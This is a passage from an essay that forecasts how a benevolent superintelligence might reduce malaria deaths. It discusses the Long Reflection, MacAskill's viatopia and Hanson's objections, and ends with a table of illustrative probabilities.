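The test should allow for changes that would have happened anyway. Burkina Faso's reported malaria deaths fell by 44% in a single year, according to allAfrica. *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that cases in Malawi fell from about 2.4 million in the first half of 2025 to around 1.8 million a year later. The head of Malawi's malaria programme credited bed nets and public awareness campaigns. If a superintelligence had arrived just before either fall, many people would have credited it instead. Worldwide deaths make a better test than one country's because good and bad years in different countries partly cancel out.

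Nobody can list every relevant surprise in advance. A benevolent AI might stop working on malaria for a year to prevent a nuclear war, and that shouldn't count against it. But a forecaster should give this explanation more weight if the AI stated it beforehand and outsiders could check it.

### When nobody knows the destination

MacAskill, a moral philosopher, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AIs would look like. But people can prepare for a choice before they know how they will make it.

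Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) proposes that humanity go through three phases, which *What is existential security?* sets out. Humanity would first make the risk of destroying its future low and keep it low. It would then spend a period Ord calls the Long Reflection working out which future would be best, and only afterwards try to bring that future about. The risk would have to be very low because the reflection could be long. *Long reflection* collects early suggestions that it might take anywhere from thousands to millions of years, and at a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

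In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill describes viatopia, a society that can guide itself towards a good future. He compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but gets a good education. Viatopia doesn't require a long wait. Even the Long Reflection, which would be one kind of viatopia, might be short in calendar time, because he thinks superintelligence could make so much thinking possible.

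He suggests that a viatopia would have things that help with almost any goal, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, ways to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He thinks that solving urgent problems one at a time, as Popper recommended, isn't enough when many huge problems arrive together. People would still have to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom.

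His formal definition is less reassuring because it counts a society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. If extinction has a value of zero, a society with a 50% chance of the best feasible outcome and a 50% chance of extinction would qualify, though few people would call that a good place to stop and think.

Keeping options open also requires taking sides. In *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill suggests preventing AI-enabled autocracy, delaying claims to resources in space, giving new global institutions an expiry date and slowing the intelligence explosion. Each of these would block something that somebody wants, such as settling another planet soon. Expiry dates have a precedent in Intelsat, the international satellite project, which began under interim agreements and moved to permanent ones about nine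 years later. MacAskill warns that many of his suggestions may turn out to be mistaken or even harmful.

*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes a stronger objection from the economist Robin Hanson. He argues that small local choices add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse, and that preventing such changes for centuries would take something like a world government. People would get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If a small group could veto ending the arrangement, it might last forever.

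One commenter replies that the reflection could allow most changes and forbid only those that are irreversible even in principle. Hanson answers that if people are willing to sacrifice enough, it isn't clear that anything except total extinction is irreversible. Others accept that a permanent reflection would be bad but think extinction would be worse. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that limits on physical progress could damage people's ability to reason and make moral progress, which would defeat the purpose of the reflection.

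Hanson's argument is strong against a general freeze lasting centuries but much weaker against a few temporary limits, such as a ten-year ban on claiming asteroids. Even with temporary limits, someone has to choose which options to protect. Delaying a gene drive protects the option of keeping wild mosquitoes as they are, but children the drive would have saved die and lose every option they had. Putting an expiry date on the drive's permit wouldn't resolve this either, because a self-spreading drive would continue after the permit ran out.

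### A worked forecast for malaria

This forecast applies if a superintelligence exists and acts on values that give real weight to a child's survival. It must also be able to direct laboratories and spend at least twice the $3.9 billion that the world spent on malaria in 2024. Most governments in affected countries must let it work there, though individuals may refuse its help. The forecast period starts when all these conditions hold. "Malaria" means the forms that normally pass between people through mosquitoes, and the death toll is WHO's worldwide estimate, which was 610,000 in 2024.

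The confidences are illustrative. They come from judgement, not from a model, and a careful reader could reasonably change most of them.

| Forecast | Confidence | Grounds | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria won't end within a month | 98% | Many people already carry the parasite, and treatment has to reach them | A remedy that spreads far faster than any known one |
| The AI will try to reduce malaria deaths | 97% | Most accounts of the good support it | The AI ends working programmes and puts nothing in their place |
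| Yearly deaths will halve within 10 years | 90% | Existing tools save lives where people can get them | Deaths still above 500,000 after five years, despite money and access |
| Yearly deaths will fall below 10,000 within 20 years | 75% | Dozens of countries have eliminated malaria, and better tools are likely | Parasites or mosquitoes that adapt as fast as the AI finds new tools |
| Nobody will catch malaria after 30 years | 55% | The number of countries with malaria fell from 108 to 80 between 2000 and 2024 | Wars or refusals that keep help out of some regions |
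| The AI will release a gene drive that can cross borders within 20 years | 25% | It may be the fastest method, but people may object and better methods may exist | Early agreement between governments would raise the figure, and failed trials would lower it |
| That gene drive will prevent more deaths in those 20 years than any other method | 10% | It has to be released, work well and beat every alternative | An early release followed by a steep fall in deaths would raise the figure |

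The 90% probability of halving malaria deaths relies partly on the low cost of existing tools. *Ending malaria in Africa* (Fatade, 2026) puts the cost of buying and delivering a long-lasting net at $4 to $7. One net for every two of Africa's roughly 1.5 billion people would cost about $3 billion to $5 billion, and the nets last for years. Nets alone might not halve deaths, because many mosquitoes resist the insecticide on them, but the AI could add vaccines and drugs. The remaining 10% covers risks such as wars and the AI choosing to help less than people expect.

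A forecast of no malaria cases deserves much less confidence than a forecast of few malaria deaths. According to the ICIR, 37 countries without a malaria-free certificate had fewer than 1,000 cases each in 2024, so getting close to zero is clearly possible. WHO has called ending malaria "in our lifetime" a real possibility. But a single region at war could sustain the disease, and an AI that respects refusals might not be able to reach everyone there.

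The last figure for gene drives can't be higher than the one above it, because a gene drive can't prevent the most deaths unless someone releases it. Forecasters make the same mistake as the analysts in Istanbul if they find the story of a gene drive's success more convincing than the bare claim that the AI would release one.

All of these confidence levels assume that the conditions hold. Someone might give the conditions a 20% chance of holding by 2040, and malaria deaths a 35% chance of halving by 2050 if they don't. That person's overall probability of a halving should be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.35, or 46%. The possibility of a superintelligence raises the estimate by 11 percentage points, which might be enough to change a ministry's plans for a drug factory.
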